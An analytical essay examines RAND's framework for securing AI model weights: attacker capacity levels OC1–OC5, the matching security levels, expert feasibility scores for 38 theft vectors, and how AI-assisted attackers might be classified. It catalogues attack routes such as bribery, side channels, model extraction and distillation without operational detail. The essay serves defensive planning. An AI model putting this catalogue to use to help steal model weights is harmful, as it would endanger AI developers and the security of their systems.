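Suppose a ten-person criminal team pays the same researcher to help. The operation's level depends on when the team recruits the researcher. An OC3 team has no *preexisting* access, but the definition doesn't rule out gaining access later. If the team starts without access and bribes the researcher in the second month, the bribe comes out of its $1 million budget and the operation is still OC3.

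The operation is harder to classify if the researcher was already working for the gang when it began. The team then has everything the OC3 reference operation has, plus access that the definition explicitly excludes, and it has far more money and skill than the insider in the clause. It therefore exceeds both of the attackers that define OC3, but it has a tenth of OC4's staff and budget and no state resources. "OC3, with access from the start" describes it better than OC3 or OC4 alone.

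Whether SL3 would stop this team is uncertain. Measures that work against hackers and insiders separately may fail when the two cooperate. The researcher can tell the hackers what the company monitors, and the hackers can supply tools that the researcher could not build. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, and the researcher might get the team through one while the hackers break the other.

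RAND anticipates part of this problem. It advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and to hire an elite outside team, informed about the design and code, to attack their systems and test for insider threats. A company that gave those testers an employee's access and let them use their full skills would be testing its defenses against almost exactly this attack. However, the definition of OC3 doesn't require SL3 to withstand it.

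### What a single scale leaves out

STIX, the threat-information standard that RAND cites in a footnote, avoids some of these difficulties by recording an attacker's attributes separately. *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1*, published by the standards body OASIS in 2017, has seven grades of skill and six of resources. The two scales are separate because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, and an organised crime ring may back an unskilled one. Analysts can also combine labels for the kind of attacker, so the same person can be both a disgruntled insider and a spy. Other terms cover motives and roles, such as paying for an attack or carrying it out.

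The table applies these terms to the attackers discussed above. The choice of terms is a judgement, especially for skill.

| Attacker | OC level | STIX labels | STIX skill | STIX resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled researcher acting alone | OC3 | Disgruntled insider | Minimal | Individual |
| Ten-person criminal team | OC3 | Crime syndicate | Expert | Team |
| The same team with the researcher working for it from the start | OC3 or slightly above | Crime syndicate; disgruntled insider and spy | Expert for the team, minimal for the researcher | Team |

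STIX keeps differences between attackers that are lost under the OC3 label, but it doesn't show which of these attackers is hardest to stop. It also has no scale for access, so "insider" covers both a receptionist and a senior researcher. Its attributes partly overlap, too. OASIS reserves the highest grade of skill for state actors who can tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery, which takes a government's influence as well as talent.

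RAND defends the single scale by arguing that it allows a rough comparison between attackers, and that readers can adapt it because the definitions state the assumptions behind each level. The first point is persuasive given what the levels are for. Skill and resources alone give 42 combinations in STIX, and no company or regulator will write 42 sets of security requirements. Five levels in a fixed order are much easier to tie to a model's capabilities.

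The scale was meant to give companies and policymakers a common language, but two companies that adapt OC3 in different ways no longer mean the same thing by it. A company can avoid most of this confusion by stating the attacker's starting access next to the level. Outsiders can then see that "secure against OC3, including a criminal team with a recruited researcher" is a stronger promise than "secure against OC3".

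## What experts judged each level able to do

The definitions describe what an attacker has, but a company also needs to know which attacks a ten-person gang or a foreign agency could carry out. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) therefore scored the feasibility of all 38 attack vectors at each of the five levels, giving 190 scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

### What a score measures

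Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", although its chance of success could be almost one in five.

RAND asked its experts to judge every attack under the same assumptions. The attacker runs one operation against an average technology company that has only widely available protections, equivalent to SL1. If the attack vector involves defeating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence too. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if more steps remain. Running code on a random office computer with no useful permissions doesn't count.

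The probability combines three conditions: the victim has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the costs and risks. An armed break-in scores only 1 at OC3, which may reflect willingness as much as ability. The score still looks low for a level that includes well-funded terrorist organisations.

The scores count partial progress towards stealing a model as success, so they don't measure the chance of completing the theft. For example, a side-channel attack picks up signals that equipment leaks, such as its electricity use or sound. Such an attack could capture a key that decrypts the weights, even though many people, according to RAND, think it is far too slow to extract terabytes of weights. If an operation needs three independent steps that each score 4, its chance of success is between 22 and 51 per cent.

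RAND warns that the combined chance of success over repeated attempts is higher than the score indicates. Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance with some vector, which is well inside the range for a score of 1. If 100 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Real attempts on the same company are not fully independent, since they all fail if the weakness isn't there.

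It is less clear which attacker the score describes. RAND instructed the experts to consider whoever in the level is most capable of that particular attack, but a note under the published scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the level. The instructions are the better guide because the experts worked from them. On that reading, no single attacker has all the abilities in the OC3 column. The hackers may account for the high score on zero-days, and an employee for the score on physical access to sensitive systems.

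### How the experts reached the scores

The team first asked experts for their own estimates, then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that experts generally agreed, or only that few of them looked at it closely.

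Some experts answered in words or gave ranges, so the team could not calculate a true average. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The team also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that attackers at some level could not use a vector when several had already done so. This probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because a few known successes can disprove a claim that an attack is infeasible, while it's hard to think of a case that would disprove a claim that it is feasible.

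The published table gives one number for each vector and level, with no range to show how far the experts disagreed. RAND reports that they agreed much more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. Their answers also varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks (15 of the 38 vectors), except for access to zero-days at scale. Answers were "very varied" on another 18 vectors, which involve physical access, human sources, suppliers, or unusual routes to data such as side channels.

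The remaining five attacks are specific to AI systems, and most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were. Opinions on model extraction, or working out the weights from a model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had extracted one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but that is far less than all the weights.

RAND thought the scores might be too low, especially for states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attackers may also have methods that are missing from the list. More rounds of feedback from the same experts could not fix either problem.

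### Which attacks open at each level

A vector "opens" at the lowest level where it scores above 1. The table shows how many vectors open at each level and how many score 4 or 5 there.

| Level | Vectors that open here | Total open | Vectors with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 | 29 |

The next table sorts the same 38 vectors by what each mainly requires from the attacker. Some could go in more than one column. Wiretaps, for instance, are under state power because the definitions list intercepting communications as a state resource, but criminals can sometimes use them too.

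| Opens at | Software skill | Human contact | Physical presence | State power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Known flaws that the victim has not repaired; known flaws without a full repair; password guessing; exposed logins; widening access already gained; configuration mistakes; poorly guarded copies; prompts that make a model run code | Deceiving employees | Planting portable devices | None |
| OC2 | Individual zero-days; flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with machine-learning supplies; compromised services and equipment; compromised outside code | None | None | None |
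| OC3 | Flaws in encryption or authentication; flaws in access-control code; secrets that protect a whole protocol; weaker alternative logins; model distillation; reaching isolated networks; suppliers with access to information | Bribery; extortion; access that the organisation itself approves | Reaching sensitive systems; reaching devices kept elsewhere | Zero-days at scale; wiretaps |
| OC4 | Model extraction | Placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation | Evading entry controls; defeating hardware protections; side-channel attacks; armed break-in | Deliberate backdoors in security technology |
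| OC5 | None | None | None | Military takeover |

Thirteen of the 15 vectors open to a lone attacker at OC1 or OC2 depend mainly on software skill. From OC1 to OC2, nine scores rise by one point each and the other 29 stay the same. The five vectors that open up at OC2 all involve finding unknown flaws or tampering with something the victim gets from outside.

The scores change most between OC2 and OC3, where 28 of them rise. Bribery and extortion each go from 1 to 4, the largest jumps between neighbouring levels. OC3's million dollars and ten people evidently make an attacker much more able to bribe or extort the victim's employees. Model distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the target's answers, also becomes feasible at OC3.

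Some of the OC3 scores may be too high. Attacks on isolated computer networks score 2, meaning a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success, at both OC3 and OC4, and 4 at OC5. But the appendix by Nevo and colleagues cites a review by the security company ESET of 17 malicious programs that got into such networks over 15 years, and investigators suspected a state connection in every case. Criminals may have done the same unnoticed, but there is little public evidence that their chance of success is as high as 20 to 40 per cent.

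Of the eight vectors that become usable at OC4, only model extraction depends mainly on software skill. The others require people, physical access or influence over widely used technology. State attackers also do much better with some vectors that criminals can already use, and the scores for zero-days at scale and wiretaps both rise from 2 to 4. Deliberate backdoors remain hard even at OC5, where they score 2.

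By RAND's own test, nine vectors are closed to OC1, OC2 and OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. Eight of them open at OC4, and the ninth, military takeover, opens at OC5. RAND gives the number as eight, possibly because it left out military takeover, which scores 1 at OC4 and only 2 at OC5. Nevo and colleagues write in their summary that "about a dozen" vectors are likely infeasible for nonstate attackers but feasible for states, a figure that is harder to match to the scores.

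The attacks that most clearly separate states from criminals are also among those with the weakest evidence. Of these nine attacks, seven are in categories where the experts' answers varied widely, and model extraction is in the category where they agreed that they didn't know. Only backdoors are in a category with relatively little disagreement.

OC5 is much stronger than OC4, even though military takeover is the only attack vector that first becomes feasible at OC5. The number of vectors scored 4 or 5 rises from 18 to 29. Six scores rise by two points, including those for placing a job candidate and for armed break-ins.

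### How the scores shape the defences

Under its "above 1" rule, RAND generally puts countermeasures against a vector in the security level that matches the OC level where the vector opens. Bribery opens at OC3, for example, and programmes to detect disloyal insiders first appear at SL3. Side-channel attacks open at OC4, and SL4 is the first level to require protection against the simplest of them. SL4 also adds vetting of investors, presumably because outsiders with leverage over the organisation become a threat at OC4.

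Of the 38 vectors, 28 score exactly 2 at the level where they open. Under the rule, if experts had scored any one of these a point lower, the countermeasures against it would have moved up at least one security level or, for military takeover, dropped out of the scheme. Because the scores are so approximate, some vectors could easily be a level too high or too low.

RAND also considered how measures work together, and some appear at a higher security level than the scores alone would suggest. Amateurs score 2 for finding poorly guarded copies of sensitive data and for using prompts to make a model run code. But the benchmark overviews by Nevo and colleagues don't include monitoring of copies, or measures to make the model itself more robust, until SL2.

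SL5 shows even more clearly that the "above 1" rule is only part of the method. Defending against the newly opened vectors would require only a plan for resisting an army, but SL5 also requires completely isolated storage, closer supervision and twice as many layers of security as SL4. These extra defences make sense against attackers who are far more likely to succeed with vectors that were already open, an increase the rule doesn't capture.

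SL1, the lowest level, is supposed to be likely to stop amateurs. Yet the experts, who assumed a victim with SL1 protection, gave amateurs a 3, or a 40 to 60 per cent chance, for three vectors: deceiving employees, using exposed logins and exploiting known flaws that the victim hasn't repaired. One explanation is that these are only first steps, and that most amateurs would fail later. The scores also describe the amateur who is best at each attack. Still, they fit RAND's comment that SL1 is not reliable against "all but the most trivial attackers" better than they fit the level's formal definition.

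These scores are judgements from 2024, and RAND expected some to change substantially. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: the five specific to AI systems, deceiving employees and password guessing. They noted that language models were already automating deceptive emails tailored to each victim. The scores can go out of date while the definitions stay the same. If amateurs' score for finding flaws in machine-learning software rose from 1 to 2, for example, the rule would move the first countermeasures from SL2 down to SL1. In 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected new ratings, but for the theft of training methods and design know-how instead of weights.

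## Which element decides an operation's level

The experts who scored the attack vectors had to picture a particular kind of attacker at each level. The definitions include three ways to assign an attacker to a level: the example actors, the resource figures, and the comparison with the reference operation. All three give the same level for a typical attack, but they can differ by two or three levels for unusual attackers.

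### Three readings

On the actor reading, the level depends on who is attacking. A hobbyist is OC1, a famous criminal group is OC3 and a foreign intelligence agency is OC4. On the resource reading, the staff, time and budget figures are limits, and an operation belongs to the lowest level whose limits it stays within. On the comparison reading, the figures only describe an imagined reference operation. The level depends on whether the real operation is about as capable as the reference operation, regardless of what it costs or who runs it.

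Suppose ten criminals spend four months and $2 million attacking an AI company, and half the money goes on a zero-day that the vendor patches before they can use it. The actor reading puts them at OC3. So does the comparison reading, because the wasted $1 million did not make them more capable than the reference team. The resource reading puts them at OC4, because they spent twice the OC3 ceiling.

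### Why comparison is the best reading

Nevo and colleagues describe each level's title as "an intuitive example" of the actors at that level and write that the definition after it "supersedes it", so the title doesn't decide an operation's level. OC2 is titled "Professional opportunistic efforts", but it also covers a lone professional who spends three weeks and $8,000 on one carefully chosen company, which is not an opportunistic attack.

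The levels' titles are also worded too inconsistently to decide an operation's level. OC4 covers operations by "leading" institutions in the definitions but by "major" ones in the table of feasibility scores. If titles set the levels, readers would have to work out whether a major institution is always a leading one.

An operation belongs to a level if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a certain team, which the rest of the definition's first sentence describes. The figures are part of that description. At OC3, "up to $1 million" is the budget of the ten imagined professionals. Real criminals can have a larger budget and still belong to OC3, provided they are no more than roughly as capable as that team. Nevo and colleagues could have set hard limits more briefly by writing that OC3 covers operations with up to ten people and $1 million.

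The example actors can't decide an operation's level either. The OC1 definition includes the operations of "many hobbyist hackers", which allows for hobbyists who belong elsewhere but gives no way of identifying them. To place a particular hobbyist, a reader has to go back to the comparison. The lists for OC2, OC3 and OC4 also begin with "many". OC5's example is the "handful" of operations that the most capable states care about most, and an outsider can rarely tell which operations those are.

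Comparing capabilities also fits RAND's rule that each level includes the capacities of the levels below it, because capabilities can be ordered this way, at least roughly. Kinds of attacker can't be, since an intelligence agency doesn't contain a criminal gang and a hobbyist. Resource figures don't always form such an order either, because one person with $5 million has more money than OC3 but fewer staff.

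The resource figures describe a benchmark for each level. An operation's level depends on how it compares with that benchmark, and the named actors are examples of the result. RAND tells readers to find the category that "best fits" the details of their operation, which suggests that a budget of $1,000,001 does not automatically mean OC4.

### Objections to the comparison reading

At the start of its chapter on the levels, RAND bases them on "the resources and capabilities available to the operation", and it uses a similar phrase in the methodology chapter. Resources come first both times, which seems to favour the reading that resources decide an operation's level.

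But the phrase also includes capabilities, and comparison needs both. Analysts usually can't observe a team's capabilities, so they have to estimate them from its people, money and tools. If a real operation matches the reference operation in skill, staff, time, budget and infrastructure, the two are comparable almost by definition. The resource and comparison readings therefore give different results only when one resource is out of line with the rest, or when an attacker uses resources unusually well or badly. A strict limit on each resource works worst in those cases.

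A better objection is that the "This includes" sentences also come after the titles, so they may be part of the definition that supersedes the title. Judging by the layout, this is probably right, and the sentences would then have some authority. They could have a lot at OC3, where the list opens with "many world-renowned criminal hacker groups" and goes on to well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial espionage organisations without repeating "many". If "many" applies only to the criminal groups, every industrial espionage organisation is OC3 simply because the list names that type.

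That can't be the intention, because an espionage firm with 100 staff, a year and $10 million for one target would then be OC3, despite being much stronger than a typical OC3 attacker, while a state agency with the same team would be OC4. It makes more sense to read the sentence as a list of operations that usually pass the comparison.

The actor sentences still help to show that the comparison is between operations. The examples for OC1 include experienced hackers who attack completely at random, although they are more skilled than the amateur in the reference operation. These hackers fit OC1 only if the comparison ignores skill they don't use. Without that example, a reader could reasonably think that skilled people always run skilled operations.

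The comparison reading has to be a rule with one exception, the insider clause at OC3, which admits people by their access instead of comparing them with the ten professionals. Nevo and colleagues introduce that clause with the words "Also included", which they would hardly need if insiders already passed the general test.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the capability of an imagined team. Two analysts might agree on every fact about a real operation and still disagree about whether it is comparable to what ten professionals with a million dollars could do.

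Nevo and colleagues refer readers to the feasibility scores for comparing a particular threat with the "assessed capabilities" of a level. An analyst can go through the 38 attack vectors and see which level's column best matches the operation. For example, finding and exploiting an individual zero-day scores 2 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, so an attacker who would succeed at this about 70 per cent of the time against an average technology company looks more like OC3.

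The scores separate some adjacent levels better than others. Of the 38 scores, 24 differ between OC3 and OC4, and 24 differ between OC4 and OC5. Only nine differ between OC1 and OC2, so the scores are little help in telling an amateur from a lone professional. The OC3 column also combines the abilities of hackers, insiders and terrorists, so the ten-person reference team would probably score lower on several vectors than the column shows.

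The comparison is also somewhat circular. RAND's team threw out expert opinions that known cases contradicted, which meant assigning the attackers in those cases to levels. RAND does not explain how it did so. It seldom had staff numbers or budgets for real attacks, so it presumably relied heavily on the type of attacker. If so, the scores that make the comparison usable depend partly on the actor reading. They are still worth using, since most of them also reflect experts' direct judgements, but they can't be used as an independent check on where the levels should be.

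### Where RAND falls back on titles and actors

The rest of the 2024 report uses the reference operations much less than the definitions suggest. Nevo and colleagues define SL3 as a system that can probably stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", then repeat the OC3 list of criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. They treat the other security levels the same way, leaving out the staff, time and budget figures and the comparison with a reference operation. The only number they keep is at SL4, where they repeat that the top countries can run more than 100 such operations a year.

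Repeating the actors in the SL definitions also changes some of the meaning. In the OC4 definition, the sentence about 100 operations a year describes how often the top countries can work at that level. The SL4 definition lists those countries last among the attackers, after state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. A reader of that definition alone could conclude that SL4 protects against the top countries in general, when it is meant for their standard operations, not their top-priority ones. The SL2 definition also adds the phrase "moderate-effort", which isn't in the OC2 definition.

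Each security level names its OC level in brackets, so arguably the full definition still applies and the shorter wording is a summary of it. But that summary covers only the part of the definition that RAND considers illustrative, and omits the part that determines an operation's level.

The table of feasibility scores has the same weakness. Its columns show only the levels' numbers and titles, so a reader looking up the chance that OC4 attackers can plant a job candidate will see "Standard Operations by Major Cyber-Capable Institutions" and probably imagine an institution. The experts may have done the same. RAND gave them the definition of a successful attack during discussions, but the methodology chapter does not record whether they had the staff and budget figures when they chose a score.

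Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in a chapter that leaves out the sentence about titles. Their method for analysing what experts said at the workshop puts even more emphasis on actors. They sorted the notes and transcripts by level using short descriptions, such as "state-supported or advanced actors" for OC4 and "nation-state attacks, attacks with a large resource commitment" for OC5. Under the full definitions, most attacks by states are OC4 or lower, so an analyst who followed the short description could easily have filed a remark about ordinary state hacking under OC5. This probably had little effect on the results, because the experts' numerical ratings were analysed separately.

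All this shows how people, including those who wrote the levels, tend to use them in practice. It is weaker evidence about what the definitions mean, because RAND ranks one element above another only in the passage about titles.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three readings to four attackers. The first three are invented, and the sums of money serve only to make the comparison concrete.

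| Attack | Actor reading | Resource reading | Comparison reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intelligence officer spends three weeks and $5,000 on a low-priority target | OC4 | OC2 | OC2 with ordinary tools; OC3 or OC4 with the agency's best |
| A ten-person gang emails a million people at random over four months for $200,000 | OC3 by title; OC1 or OC2 by the examples | OC3 for the whole campaign; OC1 for each company | OC1 or OC2, until the gang picks out a victim |
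| One rich person with no technical skill has $5 million to spend | OC1, if any | OC1 or OC2 by staff; OC4 by budget | OC1 alone; OC3 with ten hired professionals |
| Lapsus$, a loose group made up mainly of teenagers, breaches large companies | OC1 or OC3 | Unclear | Usually OC2; sometimes OC3 |

#### An agency's low-priority attack

Deciding the level by actor exaggerates the threat from the officer, who has one per cent of the OC4 reference team's staff. The titles of the top two levels refer to "standard" and "top-priority" operations, and neither really fits an attack that the agency barely cares about. The closest example is in OC2, which includes capable hacker groups when they carry out "lower-priority attacks".

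The resource reading has the opposite problem. Staff, time and budget all fit OC2, but a lone professional at OC2 has no colleague who can supply an unused zero-day or the target's intercepted messages. Experts gave OC2 attackers a 1 for both access to zero-days at scale and wiretaps, and OC4 attackers a 4 for both.

On the comparison reading, the level depends on what the agency lets the officer use. The agency may well hold back the best flaws it knows of, because using them on a minor target could expose them, and in that case the operation is OC2. With the agency's full stock of flaws, one officer could be at least as dangerous to the company's network as the ten criminals of OC3, and OC4 would be the safer label if the attack also relied on intercepted communications. A defender can't see in advance which tools the officer has, so it would be reasonable to plan for more than OC2.

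#### A skilled group attacking at random

The gang's staff, time and budget all exceed OC2's limits but fit within OC3's, so the campaign as a whole is OC3 if resources decide the level. But the gang is targeting a million recipients, so it spends only 20 cents and about 23 seconds of work on each. For a company with 1,000 employees on the list, that adds up to $200 and a little over six hours of work, which is less than the OC1 amateur has.

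Nevo and colleagues settle this case almost explicitly, although their examples overlap. They place experienced hackers whose attacks are "completely untargeted" at OC1 and capable groups whose attacks are merely "untargeted" at OC2. The comparison reading explains why both are so low. Most of the gang's skill has no effect on the company that receives the email, except perhaps to make the message more convincing.

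An operation's level can rise. If someone at an AI company opens the attachment and the gang realises whose network it has entered, it may put all ten people on that company for the next two months. It is then running an OC3 operation, starting from a foothold that took few resources to gain.

Some untargeted attacks also use very good tools. RAND lists WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, among attacks that exploited flaws in widely used software. According to RAND, such flaws are valuable and hard to find because they work against so many targets. A group that uses one against random victims gives each victim little attention but is still more capable than the amateur of OC1, so knowing that an attack is untargeted isn't enough to determine its level.

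#### A rich buyer with no skill

The rich buyer is an amateur but hardly a hobbyist hacker, so none of the example actors fits. The resource reading gives two answers, because the buyer's staff and budget match different levels. If an operation had to stay within every limit of its level, the buyer would be OC4, since $5 million is over the OC3 ceiling. That would put someone who can't yet attack anything on the same level as an intelligence agency.

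Money matters only when the attacker turns it into capability. The definitions count the budget spent "on the specific operation", so $5 million left in a bank account has no effect on the level. That sum would buy two zero-day software flaws at the highest market price RAND reports, or 500 at the lowest. The market is large, with one platform claiming to have received more than 15,000 submissions in eight years. But the attacker would still have to choose flaws that work against the target, use them without setting off alarms and combine them into a complete attack. RAND treats skill at combining attack vectors as a separate part of an attacker's strength, and the feasibility scores leave it out.

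Hiring people is more promising. Ten experienced professionals at $100,000 each, the OC3 budget per person, would cost $1 million and make this a standard OC3 operation, even if the buyer has no skill. With the whole $5 million, the buyer could hire 50 people at the same rate. That team would clearly exceed the OC3 reference operation but would lack OC4's legal cover and intercepted communications, so "OC4 without state resources" describes it best. However, a buyer who knows nothing about hacking may hire the wrong people, and the operation's level would then be lower than its budget suggests.

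#### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ is a harder test because it was a real group. BleepingComputer's *Lapsus$ hackers took SIM-swapping attacks to the next level* describes a loosely organised group, mainly of teenagers, with members in Britain and Brazil, that was active in 2021 and 2022 and hacked for fame, money or fun. The article names ten large companies among those affected, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. RAND's appendix uses the group as an example of what attackers can achieve by deceiving people, but RAND doesn't give it a level.

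The actor reading gives two plausible answers. Teenagers who hack for fun sound like OC1's hobbyists, while a group that extorts famous companies and makes headlines worldwide sounds like OC3's criminal groups.

The public accounts describe the group's methods better than its resources. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the attacks, and its *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) describes "relatively non-complex techniques", such as deceiving people and getting around weaker forms of multifactor authentication. One method was SIM swapping, in which an attacker takes over a victim's phone number and receives the login codes sent to it. Duo's *Lapsus$ Analysis Finds Need for Better IAM, MFA Deployments* reports that the group was active for about two years and that known software flaws played a part in only a small number of incidents. Two years is longer than OC3's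 "several months", but it covers many victims, and none of these accounts gives a budget or the time spent on each company. The group's low-cost methods suggest OC1 or OC2.

Well-defended victims do not by themselves show that an operation's level was high, because, as RAND warns, strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from the others. Robert Silvers, who chaired the review board, said in a statement reproduced by CPO Magazine that the hackers were "consistently able" to break into the best-defended companies in the world. Those companies' defences may not have covered the route the group took.

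The number of victims isn't conclusive either, because a less capable group can breach as many companies by making more attempts. Suppose a breach requires deceiving an employee and then widening the access gained, and that these two steps are independent. Nevo and colleagues' scores then imply a chance of success of 8 to 24 per cent for an OC1 attacker, 24 to 48 per cent at OC2 and more than 64 per cent at OC3. Ten breaches would take about 100 attempts at a 10 per cent chance of success, or about 16 at 64 per cent. A group could make 100 attempts in two years by trying one company a week, and its failures would not appear in the public record. The scores assume an average company with basic protection, so the true chances against these victims may have been lower.

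Lapsus$ was clearly better at manipulating people than most amateurs, but it showed little sign of the software skill that experts expect at OC3, where finding an individual zero-day scores 4. OC2 is probably the best label for its typical breach. The case for OC3 is stronger when the group was already inside another company that could help it reach the target. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Lapsus$ often used one victim's network to get into others, and a lone professional at OC2 doesn't start with that kind of access.

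### What each reading is good for

Assigning a level by the type of actor is quick and needs very little information. A company deciding what to defend against doesn't know the budget of a future attack, but it may know that criminal groups and a particular government are interested in its models. Actors are also easier to explain to a board or a legislature than person-months. This method is least reliable for capable attackers who aren't trying hard and for newcomers who don't resemble any of the listed actors, such as a lone attacker with substantial help from AI.

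The resource figures are most useful to people who control an operation. A company that wants to test its defences against OC3 can hire ten experienced professionals for several months and give them up to $1 million. It can then show an outsider exactly what the test involved, which is much harder if it claims only that the testers were "comparable to a crime syndicate". The figures also help check labels based on the actor reading. If a state's attack involved one person for three weeks, an analyst should at least hesitate before labelling it OC4.

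Comparison is the reading to use when those two disagree, or when an investigator knows enough about a past attack to judge what the attackers could do. It takes more work, and investigators may reasonably disagree by one level. They can narrow that difference by recording which vectors the attackers used, what the attackers started with and which resources they had but left unused. Anyone who disagrees with the level can then see which of those judgements to dispute.

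## How AI assistance can be counted in the definitions

RAND's definitions of the five levels don't mention AI. This probably made little difference when they came out in May 2024. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that month OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. By October 2025, the best score the paper used was 55 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker with tools like these can do more with the same staff, time and budget, and the definitions leave open whether that changes the attacker's level.

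### One professional with strong AI tools

One person who is broadly capable in information security, works for three weeks and spends $10,000 without using AI matches the OC2 reference operation. If part of the money goes to AI, the person's level depends on which standard an analyst uses.

If the standard is a team without AI, the person clearly exceeds the lone professional of OC2 and moves up to OC3. They don't have to match OC3's ten professionals, because that team marks the top of its level. Under this standard, each level stands for the same capability as in 2024, so SL3 still has to stop the same attacks. But more attackers reach the higher levels, so a company with SL2 defences is safe from fewer people than before.

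If resources determine the level, the person stays at OC2, because one person, three weeks and $10,000 are all within its limits. OC2 attackers then become more dangerous, and the feasibility scores for that level go out of date. RAND anticipated such changes, as it expected new insights and infrastructure to make existing attacks more accessible.

The defences would then go out of date as well. Of the 14 attack vectors that become available to attackers at OC3, seven depend mainly on software skill, such as finding flaws in access-control code. If AI brought one of them within a lone professional's reach, the countermeasures against it would generally move from SL3 down to SL2. A company that had met the 2024 benchmark for SL2 could no longer claim that it was likely to stop OC2 attacks.

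The analyst could also assume that the reference team has AI, which means comparing one professional with AI to another, and the person again stays at OC2. This method gives a different result from counting resources only when attackers have unequal AI. Someone with an exceptional private model would still be OC2 by resources, but might be OC3 when compared with a professional who has ordinary AI tools.

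All the levels rise if every reference team has AI, but the gaps between them depend on which teams gain most. The OC3 team does 6,720 hours of work and the OC2 professional does 120, a ratio of 56 to 1. If AI triples the professional's output and raises the team's by half, the ratio falls to 28 to 1. If the gains are reversed, it rises to 112 to 1. Either is plausible, because a lone attacker may gain more from AI that supplies skills a team already has, while a team can afford more computing power and has people to build better tools with it.

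| What decides the level | Level of the professional with AI | Effect on the levels | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a team without AI | OC3 | They stay fixed | Estimates of how many attackers each level contains |
| Staff, time and budget | OC2 | Each becomes more dangerous as its attackers adopt AI | Feasibility scores and defences |
| Comparison with a team that has AI | OC2 | They all rise, perhaps by different amounts | Feasibility scores, defences and the reference teams themselves |

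Comparing an AI-assisted attacker with a team without AI fits the definitions best, because comparing capabilities is the better reading in general and the descriptions of the reference teams don't include AI. It also lets analysts compare attacks from different years on the same scale. If the reference teams had AI, someone would have to decide which model each team uses and revise that choice as new models came out. An OC3 gang might have a public model with its safeguards removed, and an OC5 agency might have a secret one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't add AI to the teams in 2026 either.

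The drawback is that in a few years, experts may have to guess what ten professionals could do without AI tools that every professional uses. Even the teams of 2024 probably had a little help from AI, since language models were already automating deceptive emails. It would be more precise to give the reference teams the tools that professionals had in May 2024. GPT-4o's Cybench score suggests that this would be close to having no AI.

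A company planning its defences also needs to know what one person with $10,000 can do now, and the resource count shows this directly. An analyst can report both results, for example "OC2 resources, OC3 capability", to show that the attack was more dangerous than its cost suggests and that many other people could afford to try it.

### Budget, skill and time

Any of these counts requires a record of how much AI helped the attacker, which could go in several places in the definitions.

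Money spent on AI belongs in the budget like any other expense, but the amount is a poor measure of how much the AI helps. An attacker with a stolen account, or with a freely available model on a computer they already own, may spend almost nothing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. This suggests that the AI an attacker can get for $10,000 changes quickly, although the figure is not the price of running a model.

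Two attackers who spend the same amount can also get very different results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some ways of improving a finished model are cheap and simple, such as better prompts, further training, or software that lets it use tools. A small team or even one person could use these methods to get much more out of a public model.

AI can also count as skill. This works well at the boundary between OC1 and OC2, where both attackers work alone and differ mainly in skill and time. An amateur who can ask a model to explain an error message or write attack code has some of the professional's knowledge, but may waste much of that help if they can't tell a working attack from one that only looks plausible. Counting AI as skill fits OC5 less well, because OC5 teams have expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A model trained on public information may discover something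 new, but its training data doesn't include a government's secrets.

It is easy to exaggerate how much time AI saves, because AI speeds up work but not waiting. Suppose an operation takes four months. Three of them are work that AI can do ten times faster, and the fourth is spent waiting for an employee to open an email and keeping quiet to avoid detection. With AI, the operation takes 1.3 months, about a third as long, and even infinitely fast AI could not get it below one month.

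An analyst who uses several of these categories at once can easily count the same help twice. If a model does a week's programming, the analyst could list its fee under budget, the programmer it replaces under staff, the better code under skill and the saved week under time. It is simpler to list the fee under budget and measure the work in human-equivalent hours, where one hour is the amount of AI work that would take a skilled person an hour. The analyst can separately note any skill that the attacker didn't have before.

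### Why copies of a model are not a team of specialists

AI agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They could be counted in the staff figure, but a headcount would not measure how much skilled work they do or whether the attacker has anything like a state's resources. For example, an attacker running 700 agents against one company would have seven times the headcount of the OC4 team and most of the headcount of an OC5 team.

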